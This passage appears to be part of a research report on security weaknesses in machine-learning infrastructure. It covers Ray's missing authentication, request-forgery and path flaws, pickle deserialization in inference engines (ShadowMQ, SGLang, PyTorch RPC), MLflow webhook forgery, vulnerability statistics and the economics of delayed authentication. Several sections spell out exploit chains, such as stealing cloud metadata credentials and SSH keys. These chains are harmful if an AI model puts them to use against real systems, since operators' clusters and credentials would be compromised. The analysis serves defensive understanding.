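The other was in the log viewer, and Bishop Fox showed how reading files could lead to control of the machines. The viewer accepted any file path if the request also included a node's ID, which anyone could get from the dashboard. The firm first read the server's list of accounts to find Ray's home folder. A configuration file there gave the location of the private SSH key that Ray uses to log in to the cluster's other nodes. The firm then read the key through the viewer and logged in with it.

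Bishop Fox made its first discoveries on August 22, 2023, and McInerney reported the log viewer flaw to Protect AI two days later. When two parties independently find the same flaw within days of each other, attackers can probably find it too.

### How a forged request yields cloud credentials

CVE-2023-48023 is a case of server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests that the attacker could not send directly. Ray's dashboard had a feature that fetched logs from a web address and showed them to the user, and it accepted any web address at all. The attack on a cluster in Amazon's cloud worked as follows:

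1. The attacker asked the dashboard for a log but gave the address of the cloud's metadata service, which a stranger on the internet cannot reach.
2. The dashboard sent the request from the head node. To the metadata service, this looked like an ordinary request from a program on that machine, so it returned temporary keys for the machine's role.
3. The dashboard displayed the reply, keys included, to the attacker.
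4. The attacker used the keys from another computer, with all the permissions of the head node's role.

Bishop Fox reported that, according to Ray's documentation at the time, Ray's nodes on Amazon had full permissions by default for S3 and EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. The firm used the stolen keys to change the startup instructions of an existing machine. When the machine started, it connected to the firm's computer and gave the firm full administrative control. An attacker could also have sent other web traffic through the dashboard to hide its origin.

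Ha reported this flaw in July 2022, about 16 months before it became public. OSV's *CVE-2023-48023* (2023) gives it a severity score of 9.1.

An attacker could exploit the missing authentication, CVE-2023-48022, directly. Anyone who could reach the Jobs API could submit jobs, delete other people's jobs and read sensitive information. Bishop Fox also ran commands through Ray Client on port 10001, a route it believed nobody had disclosed before. Haex reported another route, through port 52365, where each node's dashboard agent listens. An operator who closed only the dashboard's port could therefore have left these other routes open.

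### No way to grant read-only access

Ray did offer one optional form of authentication in 2023, mutual TLS. Bishop Fox pointed out that an administrator who turned it on still could not give a user read-only access to the dashboard, because Ray did not appear to support different permissions for different users.

Suppose an administrator wants to let a manager check on a training run in the dashboard but not run commands on the head node. Ray's certificates could not separate those two permissions. They also protected only Ray's internal channels, while the dashboard and the Jobs API shared one web address outside those channels. A manager who could open the dashboard could therefore also submit a job.

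This complaint is about authorization, and a login alone would not have resolved it. Even with the shared token later added to Ray, the manager would still have had as much control as an engineer.

### Did the bugs add any privilege?

Some critics accept part of Anyscale's case. Protect AI published a tool that ran commands through the Jobs API but, as Bishop Fox noted, did not call the lack of authentication a vulnerability. *Ray Agent Job RCE* (2024), a Metasploit module that lists Haex among its authors, describes job submission as "intended functionality". *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), written for Oligo, describes Ray's behavior as a design feature that is safe in a trusted environment, though it partly blames later attacks on the assumption that users would secure their own clusters. The two sides largely agree that Ray should run the code its users send, but disagree about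 whether it should also run code from people it has not authenticated.

Anyscale replied that the bugs gave an attacker no additional privilege. If the dashboard is unrestricted, that is correct for all four bugs Anyscale fixed, because an attacker can submit a job that reads the server's files, copies the SSH key and requests credentials from the metadata service. Bishop Fox itself observed that an attacker could try to get the cloud credentials by submitting a job.

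The reply fails when some people may view the dashboard but not submit jobs. A company could have put a proxy in front of Ray that let analysts open the dashboard but blocked job submissions. All four bugs worked through requests to view something, such as a profile or a log, which the proxy would probably have let through. An analyst with view-only access could then have run commands on the head node or taken its cloud keys. This arrangement is realistic, since both Bishop Fox and Oligo Security advised operators to put a proxy with access checks in front of the dashboard if they needed to open it to others.

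Critics complained that Ray did not separate the permissions of viewers from those of people who run jobs. Because Ray had no such separation, Anyscale could truthfully say that the bugs did not bypass one.

Anyscale could fix the four bugs without conceding that missing authentication is a vulnerability. Developers fix many defects that have nothing to do with security, and a web address that runs commands by accident is a defect either way. These repairs were also easy, because checking a file's location is unlikely to break anyone's program. According to Oligo Security, Anyscale regarded authorization as technical debt, or work it had put off, and thought that adding it would be complex and might break existing programs. If this account is right, that difficulty helps explain why Anyscale fixed four flaws and left the fifth. It also suggests that Anyscale already thought Ray should eventually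 have such a check.

Anyscale's other actions suggest that it saw some security value in the fixes. It protected its hosted service against the bugs, even though customers there already had to log in. This may have been routine caution, but it would have done little for those customers if a logged-in user could gain nothing from the bugs. OSV still lists Anyscale's position that the request-forgery report is "irrelevant" because Ray belongs in a strictly controlled network. Yet Anyscale fixed that flaw too, and the fix matters mainly to people already inside such a network.

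Anyscale's reply also implies that the fixes did almost nothing to protect an exposed cluster. Upgrading to version 2.8.1 closed four flaws, at least two of which had severity scores above 9. But a stranger who could no longer inject a command through a profiling request could still submit the same command as a job. Requiring a login for every page of the dashboard would have stopped that stranger from using any of the five flaws there, and only people the operator had let in could have exploited the four bugs.

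## Which kinds of flaw recur across frameworks

Since 2024, security researchers have reported flaws similar to Ray's in PyTorch, vLLM and three other open-source projects: SGLang, an engine for serving language models, much like vLLM; MLflow, a platform for tracking experiments and managing models; and Chainlit, a framework for building chatbots. MLflow and Chainlit are not distributed frameworks, but they often run on cloud machines with the same kinds of credentials.

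The flaws fall into five groups by mechanism.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | In Ray | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open control interface | Anyone who can connect can give instructions | Jobs API | MLflow, SGLang |
| Unsafe deserialization | Received bytes run code while a program turns them back into objects | Ray Client | vLLM, SGLang, PyTorch |
| Injection and path errors | Text from a request ends up in a command or a file path | Profiling page, log viewer | Chainlit, SGLang |
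| Server-side request forgery | The server fetches an address that the attacker chose | Log proxy | MLflow, Chainlit, SGLang |
| Listening on every network interface | A service accepts connections on more addresses than it needs | Dashboard, if the operator sets 0.0.0.0 | vLLM, SGLang |

Many attacks depend on more than one of these flaws. For example, an outsider can exploit unsafe deserialization only if they can connect to the service that reads the messages.

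### How loading a pickle can run code

To send an object to another machine, a program turns it into a string of bytes, and the receiving program turns the bytes back into an object, a step called deserialization. In a data-only format such as JSON, the bytes describe numbers, text and lists. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, explains that Python's pickle format also contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out as it loads the bytes.

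The pickle of the complex number 3 + 4i, for example, amounts to a very short program:

1. Find the function called "complex" in Python's built-in library.
2. Collect the arguments 3 and 4.
3. Call the function with those arguments and keep the result.

This method can rebuild almost any object, including types the format's designers never thought of. But the sender chooses the function in step 1, so an attacker can choose one that passes text to the operating system and supply a command as its argument. Python will follow the same three steps. The command runs before the receiving program has an object to inspect, so checking afterward whether the message was of the expected type is too late.

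### Why frameworks use pickle between machines

Distributed frameworks have to move functions as well as data, and JSON has no built-in way to represent a function. An ordinary pickle stores only a function's name, so a worker that lacks the function's code can't run it. Ray and Dask therefore use an extension called cloudpickle, which can store the code too. XGBoost, a library that trains models mostly on tables of data, has the same need on a smaller scale. XGBoost's *Security disclosure* says that tools that spread its work over a cluster may use pickle to transfer callbacks, which are functions the user wants to run at certain points in training. XGBoost's developers tell operators to make sure nobody can tamper with those pickles on the network.

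Pickle is also convenient. The Python version of ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs, has a function called recv_pyobj that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. This lets a developer pass any object between two processes without defining a format for each kind of message.

Anyscale's defense of Ray is much weaker for frameworks that use pickle only for convenience. Ray exists to run its users' functions, so anyone who can submit a job can run code, whatever format Ray uses. An inference engine's internal messages contain mostly prompts, settings and arrays of numbers. If the engine unpickles them, an attacker who can send it a message can run code, which the operator never meant to let anyone do, including the people allowed to use the model.

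Even in Ray, an attacker can use pickle to reach users' computers, which job submission does not allow. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ray 2.9.1 and its users' computers exchanged pickles through port 10001. A stranger could run code on the server by sending it a malicious pickle. The compromised server could then send malicious pickles back to every connected computer, including engineers' laptops that the stranger could not contact directly.

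### How this differs from a malicious model file

Developers also use pickle to save models, and a model file can contain the same kind of malicious instructions. But the file is dangerous only if somebody downloads and loads it, whereas a malicious message can work if a port is open and a program is listening on it. The two attacks also require different defenses. A firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't stop an engineer from downloading a malicious file. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, scans uploaded pickles for suspicious contents, but that doesn't protect a server from messages sent directly to it.

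*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how five popular frameworks save and load models. PyTorch has a restricted mode that accepts only arrays of numbers and basic types from a pickle. Keras, another library for neural networks, describes a model's structure in JSON and has a "safe mode" that blocks certain embedded code. The researchers tested the protections in tools that advertise secure loading and found six previously unknown flaws that let a file run code, including some in Keras's safe mode.

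They concluded that a file format cannot guarantee security. A JSON file may contain no code, but it can name components that the loading program then finds and runs. Developers who replace pickle in their network messages face the same problem if the new messages can still name arbitrary functions.

Some flaws combine the two kinds of attack. According to CERT/CC, SGLang had an endpoint that let callers make the server load new model weights from Hugging Face, and the server fell back on unrestricted pickle for some files. An attacker who could call the endpoint could therefore both supply a malicious file and make the server open it.

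### ShadowMQ

The best-known case of unsafe messages between machines is ShadowMQ, Oligo Security's name for a pattern it found in several inference engines. The work began in 2024 with Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its language models (Lumelsky, 2025). Llama Stack used recv_pyobj on network sockets (the endpoints through which programs exchange messages) that did not authenticate the sender, so anyone who could connect could send a pickle and run code on the server.

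Oligo then found nearly identical code in other projects.

| Project | CVE record | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine the default |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a signature check on messages |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
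| SGLang | None listed by Lumelsky | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None listed by Lumelsky | Had not fixed it by November 2025 |

Lumelsky counts vLLM among the projects that fixed this flaw, but vLLM's developers declined to repair it in their older engine.

The evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, whose developers noted in a comment at the top of the vulnerable file that they had adapted it from vLLM. Lumelsky also reports that Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. For Nvidia, Lumelsky points to similar code but cites no such comment, and developers who know recv_pyobj could easily write the same line independently. The Hacker News (2025) called Meta's flaw the root cause of the others, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. It also listed two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3.

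Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet and said that some clearly belonged to working inference servers. It searched for the greeting that any ZeroMQ program sends when a connection opens. Many programs unrelated to machine learning use ZeroMQ, and the greeting is the same whether or not a program uses pickle, so the search cannot show how many servers were vulnerable.

vLLM had the same problem in another part of its code. Operators can connect vLLM to Mooncake, a system that moves a model's stored intermediate results between machines. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025), an entry in the CVE database that this nonprofit runs, the connection used pickle over unprotected ZeroMQ sockets that listened on every network interface. The developers fixed it in version 0.8.5, and installations without Mooncake were never vulnerable. To limit such exposure, vLLM's security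 guide tells operators always to give the engine a specific address to use instead of relying on the default.

### SGLang's repeated pickle flaws

Lumelsky was right to call SGLang's fixes incomplete. In 2026 CERT/CC published four notices covering 13 vulnerabilities in SGLang, and most involved pickle or a closely related serializer.

Two of the three flaws in the March notice were in services that unpickled messages from anyone who could connect. They affected only operators who had turned on either the component that generates images and other media or a feature that splits the processing of media inputs across machines. The third was in a script that replays crash reports and would run code hidden in a report file. SGLang's developers fixed all three in version 0.5.10.

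In May CERT/CC announced another pickle flaw in the scheduler of the same media component. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) describes the scheduler as "exposed to the internet by default" because it listens on 0.0.0.0. This overstates the exposure, because a firewall can still block outside connections. SGLang's *Environment Variables* still lists 0.0.0.0 as the server's default address.

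Another researcher found the same pattern in a backup service for models that SGLang splits across chips. According to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (July 16, 2026), an attack required the service to be on and the attacker to be able to reach it. SGLang's developers had started replacing pickle with msgpack throughout the code, but the setting for internal messages still left pickle on by default.

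A further notice two weeks later listed six flaws. One involved SafeUnpickler, a loader that blocked a list of functions known to be dangerous. CERT/CC reported that the list was incomplete, so an attacker could use a dangerous function that was not on it. When CERT/CC published the May and July notices, it had no patches to offer for the flaws in them, and its attempts to coordinate with the developers had failed.

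### PyTorch's remote procedure calls

PyTorch's distributed package supports remote procedure calls (RPC), in which one process asks another to run a function. A worker packs a function and its arguments into a message and sends it to the master node, the machine that started the training run, which calls the function. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5480* (2024), the master node did not check which function it was calling. A malicious worker could therefore choose a built-in Python function that runs any text as code. The record originally had a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible.

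Protect AI's huntr program issued that record as a CVE Numbering Authority, an organization allowed to assign CVE identifiers, but rejected it on October 2, 2024. A day earlier, Bonaccorso (2024) had closed Debian's report of the flaw, *Bug#1072969*, as a non-issue, citing PyTorch's policy on distributed features and the PyTorch developers' objection to the record. In March 2025, huntr issued another record for the same part of PyTorch, with a score of 9.8, but rejected it within two weeks (OpenCVE, *CVE-2024-7804*, 2025). Debian has contacted MITRE about rejecting a similar record, CVE-2024-48063.

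PyTorch's case resembles Ray's more closely than SGLang's, because the purpose of RPC is to run functions on other machines. Changing the message format would help little if a worker could still call any function. The rejections make sense if one trusted operator controls every worker. But an attacker who takes over one worker, perhaps through a malicious software package, can use the same feature to take over the master node. The code behaves the same way in both situations, so whether it counts as a vulnerability depends on whether the workers are supposed to trust one another.

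### What can replace pickle

Data-only formats are the most thorough remedy when messages contain only data. Meta chose JSON, and Modular chose msgpack, which stores similar information in fewer bytes. Developers have to define what each message may contain, which takes more work than calling recv_pyobj. The receiving program also still has to treat the contents as data.

Frameworks that must send functions can sign their messages instead, as Nvidia did with a method called HMAC. Every machine in the cluster holds a secret key k. The sender of a message m computes a short tag,

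t = HMAC(k, m),

and sends it with the message. The receiver computes the tag again from its own copy of k and unpickles the message only if the two tags match. A stranger without the key can't produce a valid tag. But the signature shows only that the sender had the key, not that the message is harmless, so an attacker who takes over one worker can sign malicious pickles and send them to the rest.

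Processes on the same machine can use local-only sockets, which other machines cannot reach. This is the simplest remedy for an engine that runs on one server, but it can't connect the nodes of a cluster. Another option is a restricted loader, and the SGLang case suggests that listing the few functions it permits is safer than listing the many it forbids. PyTorch's restricted mode for model files takes this approach. The drawback is that such a loader rejects the unusual objects that made pickle attractive.

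### Open interfaces and unsafe file paths

An attacker can sometimes steal a model without running code. CERT/CC found that an SGLang server with no API keys let strangers call two functions that copy a model's weights to other machines over NCCL. A stranger could use one to set up the transfer and the other to start it, and so obtain the entire model. The server would be working as designed, as Ray is when it runs a job submitted by a stranger.

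If an operator had set only the administrator's key, another SGLang page revealed API keys and information about the server's encryption key file. An MLflow interface much like Ray's Jobs API had a flaw, published in April, that let a caller bypass authentication. The vulnerability scanner Pentest-Tools includes a test for it, *MLflow Job API* (2026).

If a server accepts a file name from a request without checking where it leads, an attacker can supply a name that points outside the intended folder, as in Ray's log viewer. SGLang's media component had a version of this flaw in its file uploads, which let an attacker write files anywhere the server had permission to write. Writing can be more dangerous than reading, because an attacker may be able to replace a file that the server will later run.

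A flaw in Chainlit let logged-in users read files on the server. The Hacker News' *Chainlit AI Framework Flaws Enable Data Theft* (2026) explains that one of those files could contain the program's environment variables, settings that often include API keys and passwords. Chainlit's developers fixed the flaw in December 2025, along with a request-forgery flaw that the security firm Zafran had reported at the same time.

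### Server-side request forgery in MLflow

The request-forgery flaw Zafran found could expose cloud credentials much as Ray's log proxy could, but on Amazon's cloud this worked only with the older version of the metadata service. The newer version requires a program to first obtain a session token, using a kind of request that many forgery flaws can't produce. The security firm BlueRock found a similar weakness in a Microsoft tool that converts documents into text for AI systems, and it also depended on the older version.

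Attackers exploited a flaw of this kind in MLflow in August 2026. MLflow can notify other programs of changes through webhooks, web addresses to which it sends a message when something happens. It checked that a webhook's address did not lead into the private network, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) explains how an attacker could get past the check:

1. The attacker gave MLflow a webhook address on a public server that the attacker controlled, and asked it to test the webhook.
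2. MLflow checked the address, found it acceptable and sent a request.
3. The attacker's server replied with a redirect to an internal address, such as the cloud's metadata service. MLflow followed the redirect without checking the new address.
4. MLflow returned the contents of the reply to the attacker.

DNS rebinding could also defeat the check, because MLflow looked up the domain's address again after approving it.

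SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that MLflow's default server let anyone who could connect use its webhook interface without an account. The security firm watchTowr reported that attacks on cloud servers began within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE identifier, and that attackers were stealing cloud credentials. MITRE published the CVE record on August 17, and two days later CISA added the flaw to KEV, its catalog of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3, although it does not by itself let an attacker run code.

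MLflow's developers had tried to close this route before. Versions before 3.9.0 did not check webhook addresses, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-2393*, though that record describes an attacker with an account. The developers added a protection in version 3.10.0, attackers got around it, and version 3.15.0 fixed the weakness. In October Pentest-Tools listed another request-forgery flaw that attackers could exploit without an account, in a feature for scoring models' answers with outside tools. It also listed a deserialization flaw there that allowed remote code execution. Both flaws affected versions before 3.17.0.

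Checking addresses is therefore a fragile defense, because many parts of a server's code can make requests, and each needs the same check. A login on the webhook interface would have kept out strangers even when the address check failed, and requiring the newer metadata service would have made the credentials harder to steal.

### A study of 529 vulnerabilities

Wang and colleagues made the broadest attempt to count such flaws. They searched GitHub for active, popular open-source projects related to language models and collected vulnerability reports about them from CVE databases, security firms and huntr. They excluded reports that predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and removed duplicates. Two of the researchers independently classified the remaining 597 reports, and a colleague settled disagreements. The two agreed closely after a trial round and some training. The team kept 529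 vulnerabilities in 77 projects.

Applications and the tools for building them, such as chat interfaces and agent frameworks, had 50.3% of the vulnerabilities. Software for training, managing and serving models had 42.7%, and software that handles data had the rest. Tools for logging and managing models had 124 vulnerabilities across 11 projects, while model-serving software had 21 across nine.

The researchers classified 81.5% of the vulnerabilities as ordinary software flaws and 18.5% as specific to language-model systems. The table below lists some of the root causes. The largest groups it omits are a mixed category (45 vulnerabilities) and one for calculation errors and mishandled exceptional conditions (32).

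| Root cause | Vulnerabilities | Share of 529 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe file paths | 121 | 22.9% |
| Injection of commands, scripts or code | 91 | 17.2% |
| Faulty access control in ordinary software functions | 76 | 14.4% |
| Unsafe loading of models, prompts or data | 54 | 10.2% |
| Trusting a model's output too much | 24 | 4.5% |
| Server-side request forgery | 23 | 4.3% |
| Distributed training | 4 | 0.8% |

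Ray's 2023 flaws fit this pattern. Four of the five involved file paths, injection or request forgery, which were familiar problems in web software long before language models. Developers already know how to prevent these flaws, so machine-learning frameworks need not have so many of them.

The study also examined 63,243 language-model services on the public internet and found that 45.6% had at least one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit remotely. More than nine in ten of the vulnerable services ran Ollama, Open WebUI or Dify. Ollama runs models, often on a single computer, and the other two provide interfaces for using models or building applications. The figure is therefore very weak evidence about Ray or other distributed frameworks.

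### What the counts leave out

The study covers only flaws that somebody had looked for and reported, so its four vulnerabilities in distributed training do not show that such software is safe. Of the 529 vulnerabilities in the study, 348, or about two-thirds, came from huntr's paid researchers. A project can therefore have many records because its code is poor, or because researchers expect to earn money by examining it. The study lists undisclosed flaws among its limitations.

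SGLang's 13 vulnerabilities in 2026 are good evidence that its developers had left pickle in many places, but they also reflect the work of several researchers who kept looking. Sarathi-Serve had no CVE record in Lumelsky's account, even though Oligo knew of an unfixed flaw. Comparing the two projects by their number of records would therefore make Sarathi-Serve look safer without any evidence that it was.

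The rules for issuing records also affect the totals. When developers document an open interface as intended behavior, a researcher may get no record for it or have the record withdrawn. Bishop Fox filed Ray's missing authentication under one of several categories that together account for only nine of the study's ordinary flaws. Researchers can also be slow to learn that a record has been withdrawn. Wang and colleagues cited CVE-2024-5480 as one example of a flaw in distributed training, although huntr had rejected it in 2024.

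## Whether rapid growth explains the weak security

One explanation for why such familiar flaws keep recurring is that the software grew too fast. It amounts to a chain of four steps:

1. Researchers build a tool for their own work, and it wins users because it is fast and easy to start.
2. Companies adopt the tool and run it in places where its developers' assumptions about trust do not hold.
3. The developers add new interfaces that rest on the same assumptions.
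4. By the time users ask for authentication, adding it would break existing deployments, so the developers put it off.

Ray's history supports much of this account, but its developers were not too busy to notice the problem, since they described it in writing in 2018.

### Who pays for a missing login

*Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), by the computer scientist Ross Anderson, gives an economic reason to expect this pattern. Anderson argued that systems often fail because the people who could protect them do not suffer the damage when protection fails. A company trying to establish a platform also has a reason to neglect security at first, because it needs other developers to build on the platform and security checks make their work harder.

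Suppose authentication costs C to build, n clusters are running, and the check lowers each cluster's yearly chance of a break-in by p. If each break-in costs L, users as a group save n × p × L a year. The framework's developers bear only a share s of those losses, perhaps through damage to their reputation, so the check pays for itself within a year, from their point of view, only if

s × n × p × L > C.

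With invented values of $1 million for C, 1% for p and $50,000 for L, the authentication check is worth its cost to users as a group once more than 2,000 clusters are running. If the developers bear 5% of the losses, it is worth the cost to them only above 40,000 clusters. Between 2,000 and 40,000 clusters, users would be better off with the check, but the developers would lose money by building it.

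In this calculation, growth makes authentication more attractive, because more clusters mean more losses to prevent. Growth delays authentication only if it also raises C, which could happen if more programs come to depend on open access. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google warned about "undeclared consumers", programs that start using a model's output without its owners' knowledge because nothing controls access. An open Jobs API can attract the same kind of hidden user. A nightly script, a monitoring tool and a colleague's notebook may all send requests to a cluster, and its operator may learn about them only when a new login requirement makes them fail.

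If the framework's developers don't build in protection, others have to, and each platform that builds its own login for Ray repeats work that Ray's developers could have done once. On December 19, 2023, less than three weeks after Anyscale explained why Ray had no authentication, Postlethwait (2023), in *RayCluster Authentication*, proposed that CodeFlare, a separate open-source project, put OpenShift's login in front of Ray's dashboard and programming interface.

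### A tool built for speed

The first step in the chain is well documented for Ray's goals. Moritz and colleagues wanted Ray to handle millions of tasks a second, to run tasks lasting from milliseconds to hours, to support computations whether or not they keep data between steps, and to let the result of one task determine what runs next. None of their stated requirements concerned who could connect to a cluster.

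Ray's developers largely achieved the speed they wanted. In tests on Amazon's cloud, Ray ran more than 1 million empty tasks a second on 60 machines and 1.8 million on 100. Users could install it with one short command. In 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* praised the effortless installation, noted that Ray required little skill in Python, and reported that the project had 30,000 stars on GitHub. Speed and ease of use probably attracted users, but nobody has shown that requiring a password would have driven many of them away.

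Ray also inherited a trust assumption from Redis, the open-source database its control store originally ran on. Redis is designed for "trusted clients inside trusted environments", according to its documentation. Anyone who could connect to Ray's database could interfere with the whole cluster.

Ray's developers recognized early that an exposed Redis database was dangerous. On October 16, 2018, *Add password authentication to Redis ports* (Schafhalter, 2018) added an optional password for the database and a page of security advice. On that page, the developers named unauthorized access to Redis as the most common threat and warned that an intruder could use it to run arbitrary code. They recommended a trusted network but admitted that this was "not always feasible", so they offered the password to operators whose clusters were on the internet and who could not set up a firewall. Ray's tool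 for launching clusters on Amazon's and Google's clouds also set firewall rules that blocked outside access to Redis.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the growth explanation. Less than a year after Moritz and colleagues introduced Ray, its developers had described the attack, recognized that some operators could not follow their advice, and built a partial remedy. In 2018 they offered a password specifically to operators who had no firewall, whereas Anyscale feared in 2023 that a login would give operators a "facade of security".

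The password was weak protection, though. In the forum thread *Custom Redis Password?*, a user reported that Ray clusters seemed to share one fixed default password, and another explained how to change it. Anyone could look up such a default. The password also covered only the database. In 2023, a user of Ray 2.6 could not find a way to protect a cluster with a password.

### From the laboratory to production

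The main dated events in Ray's security history are as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | Moritz and colleagues introduce Ray |
| October 2018 | Ray gains an optional database password and a security page |
| February 2020 | A user asks how to keep Ray's database on localhost, and a related code change is proposed on GitHub |
| November 2023 | Anyscale says the missing authentication is not a bug but promises to add the feature |
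| November 2025 | Ray 2.52.0 introduces an optional token |
| August 2026 | The token is still optional, though Anyscale is working to make it the default |

The 2020 question came from lccycc, a user of Flow, a project that depended on Ray. The person who answered contacted Ray's developers, and less than three hours later a proposed change was open on GitHub. lccycc asked for a way to limit who could connect, rather than for authentication, but the request shows that at least one user was worried about Ray's open ports more than three years before the 2023 disclosures.

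By early 2024 Anyscale was listing Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that used Ray in production. Questions on Ray's forum show what some company users needed. In *Add Protection to Ray Jobs/Client?*, Pisoni did not want everyone who could open the dashboard to be able to submit jobs in production. The answer was that Ray had no concept of users or roles, and that Pisoni might have to build a gateway to filter requests. Another user, mark, wrote in *Proper way to serve the Dashboard* that port forwarding, one of the recommended ways to reach the dashboard, was "not realistic in enterprise scenarios".

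In *Securing the Ray clusters*, a user running Ray on Amazon's Kubernetes service worried that anyone who knew where the cluster was could run code with its permissions. The user was told that feature requests were welcome but that there were probably no plans to add authentication. The user answered that this would be a "deal-breaker" for some enterprise customers.

These threads are undated and too few to show how common the problem was. They do document companies using Ray in settings where not everyone who could connect to a cluster should have been allowed to run code on it. But they also suggest that growth created demand for authentication, and that Ray's developers risked losing users by leaving it out.

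The assumption could fail in small research groups too. *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster* describes a few machines running Ray 2.6 and managed by hand. Setting up a firewall required administrator rights, so the user had to ask the system manager, and it was hard to know which ports to block. The user told Ray to use the localhost address, but the control store still accepted connections on all of the machine's addresses. The user then blocked outside access to that port and worried about the others. Ray was supposed to suit small clusters like this one, so rapid growth can't fully explain the mismatch.

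### New interfaces and old assumptions

In 2018 Ray's developers were mainly worried about one way into a cluster, the Redis database. Ray's later documentation warns about three others: the dashboard, the Jobs API and Ray Client. Moritz and colleagues had noted that keeping Ray's state in one central store made it easy to build tools for debugging, profiling and visualization. Those tools became part of the dashboard, which had four of the five flaws disclosed in 2023.

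The record shows that developers added new interfaces without adding a login, but not why. They may have carried over the old assumption without thinking about it, or considered the question each time and reached the same answer.

Even after Ray had authentication, developers could overlook it when they added new components. KubeRay supported tokens from version 1.5.1, and version 1.6 later added an early form of the History Server, which gives access to records such as job history. Anyscale reports that neither part of the History Server sent the token that Ray's dashboard required, so operators could not use the server with token authentication until version 1.7. This gave operators who wanted the History Server a reason to leave authentication off, although the mistake did not itself let strangers in.

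Ray's developers have knowingly postponed authorization as well. In a *REP* proposal for token authentication on Kubernetes, andrewsykim (2025) passed on advice from an internal security review at Google to introduce separate read and write permissions early because they could be "difficult to retrofit". A participant from Anyscale supported using Kubernetes to identify users but called detailed permissions inside Ray a "pretty huge undertaking", partly because jobs can run on machines with special privileges. The group decided to leave detailed permissions for later.

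Releasing the token without a complete permission system may have been the right decision, since waiting could have delayed a useful feature. But permissions will be harder to add if many users come to rely on one token for everything. Rapid growth would then explain weak authorization more clearly than it explains weak authentication.

### What authentication costs

One cost is speed. TLS slows small workloads the most, according to Ray's *TLS Authentication*, but Ray's developers give no figures.

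Tests by NetApp, a data-storage company, give a rough idea of how much encryption slows connections to a network file system. Performance stayed within about 10% of the unencrypted version on machines with network cards that handle the encryption, but it could fall further on machines without them. TLS requires extra exchanges when a connection opens, but not for every request. A distributed framework sends different traffic from a file system, so these results do not predict how much encryption would slow Ray.

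The slowdown also depends on how often the software checks. Suppose, for illustration, that a check takes one millisecond. If Ray ran one before every five-millisecond task, each task would take six milliseconds and the cluster would complete a sixth fewer tasks in the same time. A single check at the start of an hour-long job would add only one millisecond to the whole job.

Token authentication is also disruptive. When it is on, the command that starts a head node fails unless the operator has already created a token. According to Ray's token guide, every machine and every program that connects needs the same token. By default, this includes monitoring programs that collect performance figures. Saglam wrote in 2025 that Ray would introduce authentication gradually to ease migration.

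Whether fear of disruption caused the long delay is less clear. The evidence for it is Oligo Security's secondhand account of Anyscale's thinking. An optional check breaks nothing for people who leave it off, and Ray's developers, who added an optional password in 2018 and an optional token in 2025, could have offered something similar in between. The risk of breaking deployments explains much better why they waited to turn authentication on by default than why they waited to build it.

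### What keeps maintainers busy

Ray's maintainers may also have had more urgent work. Research on similar frameworks gives some idea of what that work involves. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 fixed bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, three frameworks for training and running large language models. The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect behavior and failed builds. In one case, Colossal-AI's developers had set a communication buffer to 12 terabytes, which slowed the program, and later changed it to 12 megabytes.

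About 48% of the fixes changed ten lines of code or fewer, but one took developers nearly five months and changed 1,775 lines across 37 files. Adding authentication throughout a framework is likely to resemble the larger job, because every component has to check requests and every program that connects has to identify itself.

The study has no category for security flaws and does not include Ray. Yu and colleagues collected only closed issues that developers had labeled as bugs and linked to an accepted fix, so a missing login that developers considered intentional would not have appeared. Maintainers may put security off because an open port causes no trouble until an attacker finds it, while a crash interrupts someone's work and leads to a complaint, but the study does not show that they did.

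### Explanations that don't depend on growth

The best-documented rival explanation is that Ray's developers deliberately left out authentication. Anyscale called its absence "a long-standing design decision", according to TechTarget, and the 2018 security page confirms that the developers had long relied on a closed network. That choice explains how the weakness began, but growth may explain why it became more serious, because a decision that is reasonable for a few colleagues on a private cluster is riskier when thousands of strangers run the software.

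Another possible cause is the habits of scientific computing. Researchers often log in to a shared machine before they start a program, and the program is designed on the assumption that everyone with access can be trusted. Ray is not the only framework built this way. Dask's *TLS/SSL* explains that Dask's machines also exchange data without authentication or encryption by default. The copied code behind ShadowMQ appeared even in Sarathi-Serve, a research engine that was never as popular as Ray, so a framework can have weak security without growing quickly.

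Anyscale may have had a commercial reason to leave authentication out of the free version of Ray, though no document shows that it did so to increase sales. Its paid hosted service had authentication, which gave customers who needed a login a reason to pay. But the omission might have driven some of them to another framework, as the "deal-breaker" comment suggests. PyTorch's developers also left authentication out of their distributed features, though they had no hosted version to sell, and Anyscale eventually made token authentication available to all Ray users. The hosted service shows that authentication around Ray was technically possible well before 2025.

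### How growth brought security to Hadoop

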